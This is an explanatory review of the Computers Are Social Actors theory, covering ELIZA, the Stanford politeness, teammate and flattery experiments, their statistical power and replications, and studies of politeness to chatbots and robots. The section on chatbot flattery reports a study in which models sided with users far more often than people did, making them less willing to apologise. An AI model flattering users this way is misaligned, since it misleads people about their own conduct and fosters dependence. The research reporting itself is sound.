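# Computers Are Social Actors: Why People, Including Children, Attribute Warmth, Presence and Personality to Robots and Chatbots

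## What it means to treat a machine as a social being

Computers Are Social Actors (CASA) is the claim that people apply to computers the social rules they apply to one another, such as politeness, while knowing that a computer has no feelings to hurt. Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University, and his colleagues proposed it in the early 1990s after a series of laboratory experiments, and the name now refers to both the claim and the kind of experiment behind it. Other researchers have since extended the idea to voice assistants, robots and chatbots. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had already encountered this behavior in the mid-1960s among people using his program ELIZA.

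### ELIZA and the people who confided in it

An ELIZA user typed a sentence on a typewriter linked to a distant computer, and the reply appeared on the same sheet of paper. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained in detail how the program worked because he wanted to dispel its air of magic.

The program scanned each sentence for keywords. The largest dictionary at the time held about fifty. The highest-ranked keyword in the sentence determined the reply. In "I know everybody laughed at me", the word "everybody" outranked "I", because Weizenbaum thought that people who talk about everybody usually have somebody specific in mind. The reply could then be "Who in particular are you thinking of". Each keyword came with templates for splitting a sentence and rules for reassembling some of the pieces. "It seems that you hate me" fits the template "anything, *you*, anything, *me*". The program discarded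 the opening, kept "hate", and put it into a stock phrase to produce "What makes you think I hate you". It would have treated any other verb the same way. If it found no keyword, the program printed a filler such as "Please go on" or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

The best-known set of rules, DOCTOR, imitated a therapist using Carl Rogers's approach, which encourages clients to do most of the talking. Weizenbaum picked this role because a therapist can seem to know nothing without appearing strange. A patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking, not that the therapist has never heard of boats. Users made the same assumption about ELIZA, and so credited the program with understanding it lacked.

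Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum was building a platform for research into how people interpret, and misinterpret, a conversation with a machine, not trying to invent a chatbot. Even so, the strength of people's involvement surprised him. Berry and Ciston (2024), in *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, collect his later accounts of his secretary's response to the program. She had watched him work on it for a long time and knew it was a machine. One day she asked to try it, typed a few sentences, and then asked him to leave the room. By 1976 Weizenbaum was writing that short exposures to a simple program could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

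The story of Weizenbaum's secretary is weak evidence that ELIZA made people delusional. Berry and Ciston, who looked for her in the MIT archives, wondered at first whether she was a composite of several users, though by August 2024 they were fairly sure they knew her name. By Weizenbaum's own account, she knew she was typing to a program. She did send him out of the room, but he was her boss, and someone who wanted to write in a diary might do the same. ELIZA also left a printed record, which Montfort compares to a diary in a passage reproduced in *The Limits of Computation*. Better evidence of confusion is a brief remark in Weizenbaum's 1966 paper that some subjects were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human.

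### Response, impression and belief

Weizenbaum's stories mix several things that researchers can measure separately. A *social response* is behaviour toward a machine that follows a rule of human social life, such as thanking it or returning a favour. An *impression* is a rating of the machine on a scale such as friendly, warm or competent. A *considered belief* is what a person says after reflection about whether the machine has thoughts, feelings or a personality.

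A woman might ask the voice assistant in her kitchen to set a timer and then say "thank you". The thanks is a social response. If a researcher asks her to rate the assistant's friendliness on a seven-point scale, she may give it a five, which is an impression. If the researcher then asks whether the assistant would have minded not being thanked, she may laugh and say of course not, and that answer is her considered belief. These are consistent with one another, and they can occur in other combinations. Her brother might bark orders at the same device and also rate it a five. Her six-year-old might never thank it and still tell the researcher that it gets lonely at night.

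Each measure can also mislead on its own. She may say thanks out of reflex, or to show the six-year-old good manners. "Friendly" may describe only the style of the voice, as it might describe a typeface. Her denial may be what she thinks a sensible adult should say.

The distinction matters for reading the older literature because "ELIZA effect" mostly refers to belief. Berry and Ciston quote the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who defined it as a susceptibility to "read far more understanding than is warranted" into strings of symbols. CASA concerns responses, which Nass and his colleagues held occur in people who have no such belief. Politeness to a computer is therefore evidence for CASA but not of the ELIZA effect, and the reverse is true of overrating a chatbot's understanding.

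### The machines and their social cues

Research on CASA began with a plain computer. In *The Media Equation*, the 1996 book that brought the work to a wide audience, Reeves and Nass describe a black computer with a black-and-white monitor that displayed text and buttons, with no pictures, no voice, "not even an icon". Later researchers turned to voice assistants such as Apple's Siri, which take spoken requests and reply aloud, and to social robots, which have bodies and are built to interact with people by social rules. Most recently, researchers have turned to LLM chatbots such as ChatGPT, which converse using a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it.

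These machines differ in their *social cues*, the features that people read as social.

| Machine | Social cues it typically offers |
|---|---|
| Text-only desktop computer, 1990s | Written language, turn-taking, a role such as tutor |
| Voice assistant | A voice that people hear as male or female, a name, the word "I", turn-taking |
| Social robot | A humanlike or animal-like body, a face, gaze, gestures, movement, often a voice and a name |
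| LLM chatbot | Fluent language on almost any subject, the word "I", replies that fit earlier parts of the conversation, phrases of sympathy or praise, in some versions a voice |

Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, separate a cue, which is a physical or behavioural feature, from a social signal, which is the meaning a perceiver takes from it. For example, a curved mouth on a robot's screen is a cue, and the cheerfulness a visitor sees in it is a signal. They propose that any one primary cue should be enough to set off a social response. These cues are a face, eye gaze, gesture, a human-sounding voice and a humanlike or animal-like shape. They class language, size, motion and a machine-sounding voice as secondary cues, with weaker and less reliable effects. In one study they cite, people let a short robot come closer than a tall one, but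 the difference faded over three weeks of repeated trials. Motion has the most effect when people can see meaning in it. A robot that gave way to people in a hallway gave them a stronger sense of a social being than one that did not.

The ranking doesn't easily explain why people responded socially to ELIZA and the text-only computers of the 1990s, which had none of the primary cues. Text chatbots have none either. Lombard and Xu's partial answer is that responsiveness, the way a machine's output depends on what the user has just done, should be enough by itself. That seems right for ELIZA, which mainly handed users' words back to them. But Lombard and Xu concede that research has not yet ranked the individual cues by strength, so their division is a proposal that still needs testing.

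### How an experiment tests for a social response

Weizenbaum saw in 1966 that anecdotes would not settle what people believe about a machine. He suggested degrading ELIZA's performance step by step to find the point at which people stopped believing they had a human partner, and he asked what people would come to believe about a machine if they knew from the start that it was one. Reeves and Nass studied how people behave instead. They took a finding from social psychology about how people treat one another, replaced one of the people with a computer in both the finding and the description of the method, and ran the experiment.

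Suppose the rule is that people return favours. A researcher has each participant work with a computer that gives useful help. Afterwards a computer asks the participant to do a tedious task for as long as he or she is willing. For half the participants the request comes from the computer that helped them, and for the other half from an identical computer across the room. Chance alone decides who gets which (random assignment), so patient people, or people who like computers, are about as likely to land in one group as in the other. The second group is the comparison condition. Its members had the same help and the same good mood, so if they work for less time, the likely reason is that they did not feel they owed the second computer anything.

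The minutes of work measure a social response. The researcher could also measure participants' impressions by asking them to rate how well "friendly" describes the computer, perhaps from one to ten, and their considered beliefs by asking at the end whether a computer can be owed a favour. Ratings sometimes measure behaviour too. The politeness experiments that made CASA famous tested whether people rated a computer more kindly when that same computer asked for the ratings.

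Suppose the first group works for 14 minutes on average and the second for 12. Whether two minutes is a lot depends on how much people vary anyway, and *effect size* takes care of this. The usual measure, written *d*, is the difference between the two averages divided by the spread of individual scores, or standard deviation:

*d* = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

With a standard deviation of 4 minutes, *d* is 2/4, or 0.5. Researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A *d* of 0.5 means about 69 per cent of the first group worked longer than the average member of the second, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. So even a medium effect leaves the two groups overlapping heavily, and many individuals show no sign of the rule.

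Small experiments often miss small effects. The first politeness experiment that Reeves and Nass describe had 22 participants, eleven to a group. A study of that size has at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if *d* is about 1.25 or more. When such a study does find an effect, luck may have helped, and the true effect may well be smaller than the reported one.

A *direct* replication repeats a study with the same procedure and new participants. A *conceptual* replication tests the same idea by other means, such as by replacing the desktop computer with a talking robot. A failed direct replication casts doubt on the original result. A failed conceptual replication is harder to interpret, since the idea may be wrong or the robot may lack something the computer had. CASA studies are also harder to replicate because researchers can't find participants for whom computers are still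 a novelty, even if they can find an old computer.

The recipe also does not test whether people are as polite to a machine as they are to a person. Reeves and Nass counted an experiment as a success when its results matched the earlier finding about people, but a match shows only that the pattern is the same. Comparing the amount of politeness requires another group who deal with a human being in the same laboratory, and the recipe does not include one.

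### The claim and its extension

In *Computers Are Social Actors*, a talk at Stanford in November 1992, Nass (1992) claimed only that people "can be induced" to use social rules when they evaluate computers. By 1996 Nass and his colleagues were writing that the social rules and dynamics of human interaction also apply to interaction with computers. In this form, CASA holds that people follow social rules with computers in response to very few cues, even though they know better and will deny it afterwards. In the 1992 abstract, Nass wrote that experienced computer users anthropomorphize, or attribute human characteristics to something that is not human. Four years later, Reeves and Nass called anthropomorphism rare and said that it was not the basis of their findings.

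The *media equation* is Reeves and Nass's extension of CASA from computers to all media. It states that media equal real life: people respond to computers, television and pictures as they respond to real people and places. These responses include physical reactions as well as manners. Movement on a screen, especially toward the viewer, commands attention as a real approaching object would. Reeves and Nass based the equation on thirty-five studies and said that it held for every group they had tested, including children and technology experts. They allowed that people can override the response by thinking, but only with effort and not for long. The media equation is a much stronger claim than CASA. One convincing case of politeness to a computer is enough to show that people sometimes treat computers socially, but evidence that people reliably treat the machine differently from the person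 would count against the claim that media equal real life.

The first question is whether the original results hold up when other laboratories rerun the experiments. The next is why people would be polite to a computer at all, whether from habit or because some part of them does see a mind there. Ratings of presence, warmth and personality need separate treatment, since a high score need not mean that anyone believes in a companion behind the screen. Children may differ from adults in all of this. Reeves and Nass recruited experienced computer users on the assumption that such people were the least likely to think a computer had human capabilities, but it is not obvious that long experience with newer chatbots like ChatGPT has the same effect.

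## Politeness, praise and teamwork: the original experiments and their replications

Nass and his colleagues built the case for CASA by applying the same method to one social rule after another. The Noisy Channel's blog review of his book *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop*, *slouching toward creepiness* (2010), gives Nass's short version of the method, which is to take any conclusion about what people do with other people and change it to "People will do X when interacting with a computer".

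The recipe takes its prediction from someone else's earlier research, so the experimenter can't adjust the prediction afterward to fit the results. But social psychology offers thousands of findings to choose from, and readers can't tell how many substitutions failed and were never published.

### Rating a computer to its face

The best-known experiment tests the politeness rule that people are kinder about someone's work when that person asks for their opinion. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, reran it using the Stanford group's published scripts and describes the procedure in detail.

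Each participant sat at a desktop computer for a lesson, a test and a marking session. The lesson consisted of 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of American teenagers who kiss on a first date. After each fact, participants marked on a three-point scale how much they already knew about it. The experimenter told them that the computer would choose from 1,000 facts and show fewer on topics they knew well. Everyone actually saw the same 20 facts in the same order. The story was meant to make people feel they were interacting with the machine and not just reading from it.

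Participants then answered 12 multiple-choice questions, including one about how many Americans marry their high-school prom date. They believed that each question had a correct answer, but none did. The computer told everybody that they had got the same 8 questions right, and praised its own teaching as it went through the test. When an answer was "correct", it said that it had supplied very useful facts and had therefore performed extremely well. This self-praise was meant to make it obvious what a polite person would say next.

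Finally, participants rated how well 21 items, including "friendly", "competent" and "warm", described the lesson and the marking. One group answered on the computer that had taught them, and the other answered the same questions on an identical computer in another room. To remove social cues, the designers had the program call itself "this computer", never "I", and did not have it use the participant's name.

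The version that Heyselaar repeated had ten people in each group. Those who answered on the teaching computer rated it 5.6 on average, while those who answered in the next room rated it 4.5. The Stanford group also compared how much the ratings varied within each group, reasoning that white lies vary less than honest opinions. Ratings given on the teaching computer did vary less, with an average standard deviation of 2.0 against 2.5.

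The difference between the groups is the social response, because both had the same lessons and should have had the same opinions. But the second group also walked to another room before answering, which gave the effect of the boasting a little time to fade.

### Teammates, favours, flattery and voices

In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) tested a rule from research on groups. People who feel part of a team see their teammates as more like themselves, rate their information more highly and go along with them more. Psychologists can create this feeling by giving people a team name (identity) or by making their results depend on one another (interdependence). The experiment used both methods with 56 undergraduates, in four groups of 14.

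Each student ranked 12 items, including a flashlight, a mirror and a bottle of salt tablets, by how useful they would be for surviving in a desert. A computer then presented a different ranking and exchanged comments with the student on each item. The computer's ranking was the student's, reordered by a fixed rule so that everyone faced the same amount of disagreement. The experimenters told half the students that they were on the "blue team" with the "blue computer", and the other half that they were "blue individuals" working with a "green computer". Separately, they told half the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the other half that only their own work would count.

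The shared evaluation affected every measure. Students who had it felt more like a team, called themselves more cooperative and found the computer's comments friendlier, though the comments were identical. They also moved their final rankings closer to the computer's. This last measure was behavioural, and the published statistics give an effect size of about *d* = 0.9. The team name had no effect on any measure.

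So the shared mark carried over from people to machines, but the team label did not. Nass and colleagues suggest that a label might not work between people either, if they know that their results are separate. The effect of the shared mark also has a less social explanation, because someone whose mark depends partly on a computer has a practical reason to hope that its advice is good and to listen to it. Self-interest doesn't so easily explain why the same remarks about a flashlight would seem friendlier.

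In *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (1997), Fogg and Nass studied whether people return favours to computers. Participants worked longer and better for a computer that had helped them earlier than for a different computer, and they felt happier doing it. Fogg and Nass also found signs of retaliation. Nass later reported that users in Japan would also repay a second computer, provided it was the same brand as the helpful one. This suggests that people apply the manners of their own culture to computers, including its ideas about who should be repaid for a favour.

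Fogg and Nass also tested flattery, in *Silicon sycophants* (1997). Forty-one people worked on a task with a computer and received one of three kinds of feedback: praise that they took to be sincere, praise that they knew had nothing to do with their performance, or neutral comments. People who received the empty praise felt better and liked the computer more than those who received neutral comments, and they responded much as the sincerely praised group did. Believing that the praise meant nothing did not cancel its effect on their moods and impressions.

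Eun-Ju Lee later tested computer flattery with a trivia game in which the computer's comments were either strictly factual or included extra praise. Participants knew that the computer might be wrong. According to Lee's abstract, reproduced on the Adsets Information Weblog (2008), the results were consistent with Fogg and Nass's. Lee's results also depended on whether the computer used text with a cartoon character or a synthetic voice, so the effects of flattery are less uniform than the first experiment suggested.

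An earlier experiment tested whether people were treating the computer itself, the program or the voice as a social being. Nass and three colleagues, in *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* (1993), used the rule that praising oneself counts for less than praising someone else. Their participants, all experienced computer users, applied the rule according to voice. They treated praise from a different voice as another party's opinion, and judged it more valid and friendlier than self-praise. They judged criticism of another as less friendly than self-criticism. All of them knew that a computer was producing every voice. Affection for a familiar machine does not easily explain these results, and this seems to me the cleverest of the early designs because only the voice distinguishes "self" from "other".

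### What ten people per group can show

All of these experiments were small. For an 80% chance of catching a real effect, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of people needed in each of two equal groups is roughly

*n* = 16 / *d*²

Detecting a medium effect of 0.5 requires 16 / 0.25, or 64 people per group. By the same formula, the smallest effect a study with ten people per group can reliably detect is the square root of 16/10, or about 1.3. The table also gives the smallest observed difference that would be statistically significant.

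| Experiment | People per group | Smallest true effect caught 80% of the time (*d*) | Smallest observed difference that counts as significant (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness, original | 10 | 1.3 | 0.94 |
| Flattery | about 14 | 1.1 | 0.78 |
| Teammates, shared evaluation | 28 | 0.8 | 0.54 |
| Politeness, Heyselaar's target | 64 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

If the true effect of having been taught by a computer on people's politeness to it is medium (*d* = 0.5), an experiment with ten people per group would fail to detect it more than four times in five. When the experiment did detect it, the measured effect would be at least 0.94, nearly double the true one. The statistics that Heyselaar gives for the original politeness result imply a *d* of about 1.6, almost as large as the difference in height between men and women. That seems implausibly large for a small courtesy toward a nameless computer.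 The original experiments may well have found a real effect, but they don't give a reliable estimate of its size.

The flattery study's small groups are a second problem. Its claim that empty praise works as well as sincere praise depends on finding no difference between groups of about 14, which are too small to reveal most real differences.

### The politeness experiment, thirty years on

Heyselaar planned for 64 people per group and tested 132 students at Radboud University in the Netherlands, 74 on the teaching computer and 58 on the one next door. Both groups gave an average rating of 5.7, and the effect size was −0.03. The ratings were also no more uniform on the teaching computer, with a spread of 2.2 compared with 2.1 next door.

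With groups of this size, the result is compatible with a true effect anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.3. That rules out a medium effect or anything near the original 1.6, but not a small effect of 0.2, which would take nearly 400 people per group to detect reliably.

Heyselaar's explanation is novelty. The Stanford students of the early 1990s used computers every day, but mostly for word processing and email, and few people had the internet at home. A computer that taught, marked and praised was new to them. She points to similar declines elsewhere. Children at first learned more from robot tutors than from ordinary teaching, but the advantage shrank after three weeks. People who talked to the chatbot Mitsuku over three weeks found it less likeable and less believable each time. If she is right, CASA holds only for technology that is still emerging, and people will stop responding socially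 to today's chatbots and robots within a generation. This contradicts Reeves and Nass, who held that the response is automatic and unaffected by experience.

Her review of earlier studies is weaker support than it looks, because she has no independent measure of novelty. She counts a robot asking for help in 2016 and Amazon's Alexa in a 2020 study as new, but a text chatbot in 2003 and robots in 2021 as familiar. If the label depends on how the experiment came out, no result could count against the theory. She also lists among the successes a 2018 experiment on politeness to smartphones, which were no longer new by then.

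She admits several limits. She used a modern Dell because she could not get the original model of computer, and politeness is only one of the rules that Nass's group tested. The most serious limit is that people now assume devices share data, so the students who moved next door may have thought the teaching computer would see their answers, and been polite in both rooms. Both of her averages are close to the original polite group's 5.6, which fits that explanation, but scores from different students in different decades are hard to compare, and her students may simply have thought the computer was a decent tutor.

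The original Stanford experiment included a third group who answered on paper, which could have helped to settle this because paper answers aren't uploaded. Heyselaar left that group out because paper and screen might produce different ratings for reasons unrelated to manners. She also had no group rating a human tutor, so it is possible that Dutch students in 2022 would be just as frank with a person who had lectured them on American dating habits. In that case, the result reflects their manners in general and not their view of computers.

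There is also a simpler explanation than novelty, which is that the effect was always small and the first experiment found it by luck. Heyselaar's data fit both explanations, and nobody can return to 1993 and test 132 people to find out which is right. Her title is a stronger claim than one experiment on one rule can support.

### Whether experience weakens the response

The novelty account predicts that, at any given time, people who have used computers a great deal will respond to them less socially than people who have not. Daniel Johnson, John Gardner and Janet Wiles found the opposite in their 2004 repeat of the flattery study. When the computer flattered them, experienced users felt better, judged its performance more favourably and tended to believe that it was telling the truth. Less experienced users showed no such pattern. Heyselaar lists this study among those that found no CASA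 effect, but the experienced users, for whom computers were least novel, did show one.

Johnson and Gardner (2007), in *The Media Equation and team formation*, ran a new version of the teammate experiment. They suspected that the "blue team" label had failed in 1996 because there was no red team, and experiments that create group loyalty from trivial labels always have a second group. So they divided most of their 60 Queensland students into red and blue teams, some made up only of people and some that included the computers, which were marked with a card in the team colour. The rest worked alone. The students rated a passage from a novel on six qualities, saw the computer's ratings, which were always a fixed distance from theirs, and could then change their own. They also did the desert ranking. Afterwards they filled in the questionnaire on paper, to avoid the politeness effect.

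Across all 60 students, team membership made no significant difference. Johnson and Gardner then split the sample by how experienced the students considered themselves. Team membership again made no significant difference among the 32 less experienced students. The 28 more experienced students enjoyed the tasks more when they were on a team of either kind. But those who had a computer as a teammate thought its information was worse and moved further from its suggestions than other experienced students did.

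That is the reverse of the 1996 result and of what Johnson and Gardner had predicted. They explain it by the "black sheep effect", in which a group is especially hard on a member who lets it down. On this reading, the students rejected the computer because they had accepted it as a teammate. The explanation is ingenious, but if liking and disliking a computer teammate both count as treating it socially, it is hard to see what result would have counted against the idea. Johnson and Gardner consider whether the students just found a computer teammate absurd, and reply that this would not explain why only the experienced ones reacted. But it might, because people who know more about computers may be quicker to find a computer teammate absurd.

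The evidence on experience therefore weighs slightly against the novelty account. The 2007 result comes from 28 people across three conditions, about the scale of the original politeness study. It is also hard to reconcile with Heyselaar's result. Johnson and Gardner think that practised users respond automatically, which lets social habits take over. If so, students in 2022, who had used computers all their lives, should have been very polite. Leaving aside Chiasson and Gutwin's tests with children, which also raise questions about age, the replications support neither a response that all users share nor one that fades steadily with use.

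### "Please" and "thank you" to a chatbot

People now talk with machines far more capable of a social exchange than a tutor on a desktop computer, and researchers can study the transcripts. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 249,834 conversations from the website of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from two weeks in April and May 2026. An automated system sorted users' tone into five categories from hostile to deferential, and classed 81.5% as blunt, meaning terse commands with nothing to soften them, and 5.6% as polite. The researchers checked each measure by hand on only ten conversations, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but an error large enough to make polite conversations more common than blunt ones seems unlikely.

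Many people report more politeness than the chat logs show. In the survey behind Tom's Guide's *New survey reveals how polite we are to AI assistants*, more than 55% of about 1,000 people in Britain and the United States said they consistently use polite language with AI. This figure isn't directly comparable with the one from the logs, which is a share of conversations rather than people, and heavy users supply more conversations. Still, the pattern is the reverse of what Nass found, since his participants were polite to computers but denied it.

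Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024), in *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, counted polite words message by message in about 295,000 English conversations that people had with various chatbots between April and August 2023. "Please" was uncommon in the first message, rose steeply in the second and then fell back. Thanks became more common up to the fourth message and usually came at the end. Schneider and colleagues conjecture that users begin as if typing into a search engine, read a fluent reply, and switch to the manners they use with people.

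The switch may come partly from how politeness was measured. Schneider and colleagues counted polite words as a share of all the words in a message, and first messages were the longest. One "please" in a ten-word follow-up scores ten times as high as one "please" in a hundred-word opening request. Schneider and colleagues present the switch as a conjecture that needs laboratory work.

*Mind your manners* (Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn, 2025) reports a controlled experiment in which 1,684 participants each did a series of text-based tasks with a conversational AI. Politeness, measured from the wording of the messages, declined as the session went on, recovered briefly at the start of a second task, then declined again. It also fell faster than in conversations between people, though those came from an existing collection rather than a parallel group in the experiment. Participants were randomly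 assigned an AI with no icon, a robot icon or a human face, and they stayed polite longer with the face.

Politeness recovered at the second task, which suggests that the decline was less a small version of Heyselaar's novelty effect than a sign that people are often most courteous at the start of a task and brisker once it is under way. Frequent users seemed less polite in the raw averages, but after adjustment for other differences, daily use was associated with slightly more politeness. Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, note that the experiment took place between May and July 2024 with a single unnamed model, so it may not describe behaviour toward current chatbots. They also describe an experiment by Hu and colleagues with 25 students, who were politer to ChatGPT by voice than by text. That fits the idea that a voice is a strong social cue, but the sample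 was very small.

Polite wording in chatbot messages is a looser measure than the one in the original experiment, where participants gained nothing by being kind to the teaching computer. A chatbot user may type "please" in the hope of a better answer, and sometimes gets one. Mehta and colleagues found that polite prompts improved average response quality by up to 11%, though blunter prompts did better in some languages and with some models. Bluntness is also ambiguous, because people send terse messages to colleagues too, and chatbot logs don't show how the same user would have asked a person for the same thing.

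### Flattery from a chatbot

The modern counterpart of the flattery study is about *sycophancy*, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users and tell them that they are right. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common it is. Across 11 leading models, the AI approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had voted that all 2,000 posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

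Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects of such approval. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum and read a reply that either backed them or said they were at fault. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. After approval in the live chat, they rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. These shifts were larger in the imagined quarrels. Participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had read criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approval. Participants trusted the approving chatbot more and were about 13% more inclined to use it again.

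These experiments were larger than the 1990s studies, with about 800 people in each. Fogg and Nass mostly measured how people felt about the machine, while these experiments also measured what people thought of themselves and what they would write to somebody else.

It is less clear whether these results support CASA. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues made the reply either warm and humanlike or neutral and machinelike. Style had no detectable effect on how right people felt they were or on their willingness to make amends. In another, an AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told half the participants that a person had written theirs. Participants who were told that an AI had written the reply rated it lower for quality and trustworthiness, but its approval swayed them just as much as it swayed the others.

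Supporters of CASA can point to the second result, since people responded alike to the machine and the person while rating them differently. But if a social reaction to the chatbot caused this response, a warmer manner should have strengthened it, and it didn't. The simpler explanation is that a reply arguing that you were right is persuasive whoever wrote it, as it would be in a newspaper column. Participants often called the approving chatbot "objective" or "fair", which sounds more like trust in an instrument than gratitude for a compliment.

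The participants in 1997 also knew that the praise was empty, and it worked anyway. Cheng and colleagues gave their participants no such warning, so their experiments can't show whether a chatbot's flattery still works on people who know it is empty. They also left out a neutral reply, because readers tended to take neutral replies for approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from people softening after criticism rather than hardening after praise. Fogg and Nass did have a neutral comparison group, but it contained only about fourteen people.

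## Why the response might be automatic, and the rival explanations

The people in the Stanford experiments were polite to a computer and then denied that they would ever be polite to a computer. In *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000), Nass and Moon offer an explanation meant to cover both the behaviour and the denial. They argue by elimination:

1. People apply social rules to computers.
2. The same people deny that a computer warrants such treatment.
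3. They are not addressing the programmer, or anyone else behind the machine.
4. They do not believe that the machine is human.
5. So the response is a habit. People have practised the rules of social life so often that a few social cues are enough to set them off.

For the first premise they review four groups of experiments. In one, participants applied gender stereotypes to computers or identified with computer agents by ethnic group. Another contains the politeness and favour experiments, and a third gave computers a "personality". The oddest group includes a study in which viewers thought a "specialist" television set provided better content than a "generalist" one, although a television set does not make the programmes it shows. That study measured viewers' impressions, whereas the favour experiments measured behaviour.

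Nass and Moon took the idea of *mindlessness* from the Harvard psychologist Ellen Langer. In her sense, a mindless person pays attention to only a few features of a situation. Those features trigger a routine learned earlier, which the person follows without noticing other features that show it doesn't fit. In Langer's best-known experiment, from 1978, someone asked to jump the queue at a university photocopier. Asking to copy five pages without giving a reason worked 60% of the time. Adding "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, raised the figure to 93%, about as high as a real reason did. With 20 pages, the empty reason worked no better than none.

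On Nass and Moon's account, a computer tutor's words, replies and teaching role prompt the student to be polite to it. The student would readily agree that a machine has no feelings, but doesn't think of this while using it.

The 20-page result also suggests what evidence would count against the account. Mindless courtesy should weaken when it becomes a burden or when something makes people stop and think. In the politeness experiment, students lost nothing by rating a tutor one point higher. If they were just as polite after a reminder that the tutor was a machine, or when they would lose money by overrating it, their politeness would have to come from something more deliberate than habit.

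### Old brains and new media

In 1996, Reeves and Nass gave a different reason for the same automatic response. They argue that for nearly all of the 200,000 years *Homo sapiens* has existed, anything that acted socially was a person, and anything that seemed to be coming closer was coming closer. Accepting appearances was safe, so the brain never developed a way to tell real things from media representations of them. They illustrate this with a story about Shari Lewis, an entertainer who took her hand puppet Lamb Chop to a congressional hearing on television violence. After the puppet made a statement, a senator asked, "Miss Lewis, do you agree with Lamb Chop?" and none of the senators laughed right away.

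Reeves and Nass also describe people as living mindlessly much of the time, so the habit and evolutionary explanations are easy to confuse, but they lead to different predictions. Learned habits should differ between cultures and change within a lifetime. An evolved response should be much the same everywhere and change little with experience. Nass reported that Japanese users would also return a favor to a second computer if it was the same brand as the one that had helped them, which fits a learned rule.

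The evolved-brain claim works best for bodily reactions, such as a racing heart when something on a screen rushes at the viewer. It is least convincing for the text-only computer on which the Stanford group built much of its case, because people learn to read at school and early humans had no writing. The claim also oversimplifies human prehistory, since wolves and monkeys acted socially without being people, and humans were painting horses on cave walls tens of thousands of years ago.

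Reeves and Nass accept that an occasional user can override the response by thinking about it, but a lasting change across a population would be a problem for their account. If people who grew up with talking machines stopped responding socially to a human voice from a loudspeaker, evolution could not explain the change, because thirty years is far too short for brains to evolve.

### What the denials show

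Nass and Moon's second premise depends on what people say afterwards, and a denial is weak evidence about what caused the behaviour. A student asked "Would you be polite to a computer?" probably describes what seems sensible, or what sort of person they are. Reeves and Nass themselves distrust such answers. They say people are not conscious of their social responses to media and could not confirm them even if they wanted to help, so researchers need experiments.

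But if participants can't report why they rated a tutor kindly, they also can't report that they weren't thinking of the programmer at the time. Their denials show that, on reflection, they believed computers don't deserve courtesy, but not what they were thinking during the rating. Some may have treated the machine as a sort of person for ten minutes and been embarrassed to admit it.

Politeness toward the experimenter, who had introduced the tutor and would presumably read the ratings, is another possible explanation. But both groups had the same experimenter and rated the same tutor, so a wish to please should have raised the ratings in both groups, and could more easily hide a difference between them than create one.

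The experimenter's presence matters more in studies with no comparison condition, where a participant may shake a robot's hand because someone is standing there expecting it. But people also respond socially to robots outside the laboratory. Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, report that when a robot called Smooth greeted people in the lobby of a Danish concert hall, 78% returned the greeting. At the entrance of a university building, about half of those who typed to a robot receptionist began with something like "Hi". Even in these settings, someone who greets a robot in front of friends may be doing it partly to amuse them.

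### The machine or its programmer

Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested the third premise. In their first study, all participants had the same interaction with a computer, but the experimenters told some that they were dealing with computers and others that they were dealing with the programmers who wrote the software. If people think of the programmer anyway, the two groups should respond alike, but they differed significantly. A second study replaced the programmer with an imagined person in another room, whom participants were supposedly reaching through the computer, and the groups differed again. Sundar and Nass concluded that people respond to the computer as a source in its own right.

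The result counts against the idea that everyone who uses a computer thinks of themselves as addressing a programmer. But both groups received a description, so the studies can't show what people have in mind without one. Being told that you are dealing with programmers while you sit alone at a computer is also odd enough to change how you respond.

Other experiments confirm that such descriptions can matter. Reeves (2023), in *Virtual and real*, cites studies in which people interacting with on-screen characters were more aroused and learned better if they believed a real person was in control. The difference supports the third premise, because it implies that people don't normally imagine a person there. It fits less well with his 1996 claim with Nass that the brain has no switch for telling the real from the mediated, since merely believing in a human partner changed the response.

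The fourth premise is nearly certain but rules out little. Reeves and Nass define anthropomorphism as a mistaken belief that inanimate objects are human, and hardly any adult believes that of a computer. People could still hold a weaker belief, such as that the machine has something like intentions, and the psychologist Nicholas Epley and his colleagues have developed a theory of such attributions. An argument by elimination also needs to consider every alternative, and one alternative is that people are playing along.

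### Playing along with a character

Herbert Clark, a psychologist at Stanford who studies how people use language, and Kerstin Fischer, who studies human–robot interaction at the University of Southern Denmark, argue that people treat a social robot as a *depiction* of a social agent, much as they treat a hand puppet. In one of their main examples, the English-speaking robot Smooth offered water to three Danish adults, whom they call Arne, Beth and Carl, and said "Cheers!" Beth lifted her glass and said "Cheers" back, although the robot had no arms to raise a glass. Then she laughed and spoke in Danish to the two men, which would be rude in front of an English-speaking guest. Arne had walked around the machine to see what it was carrying. Carl hung back and watched it out of the corner of his eye.

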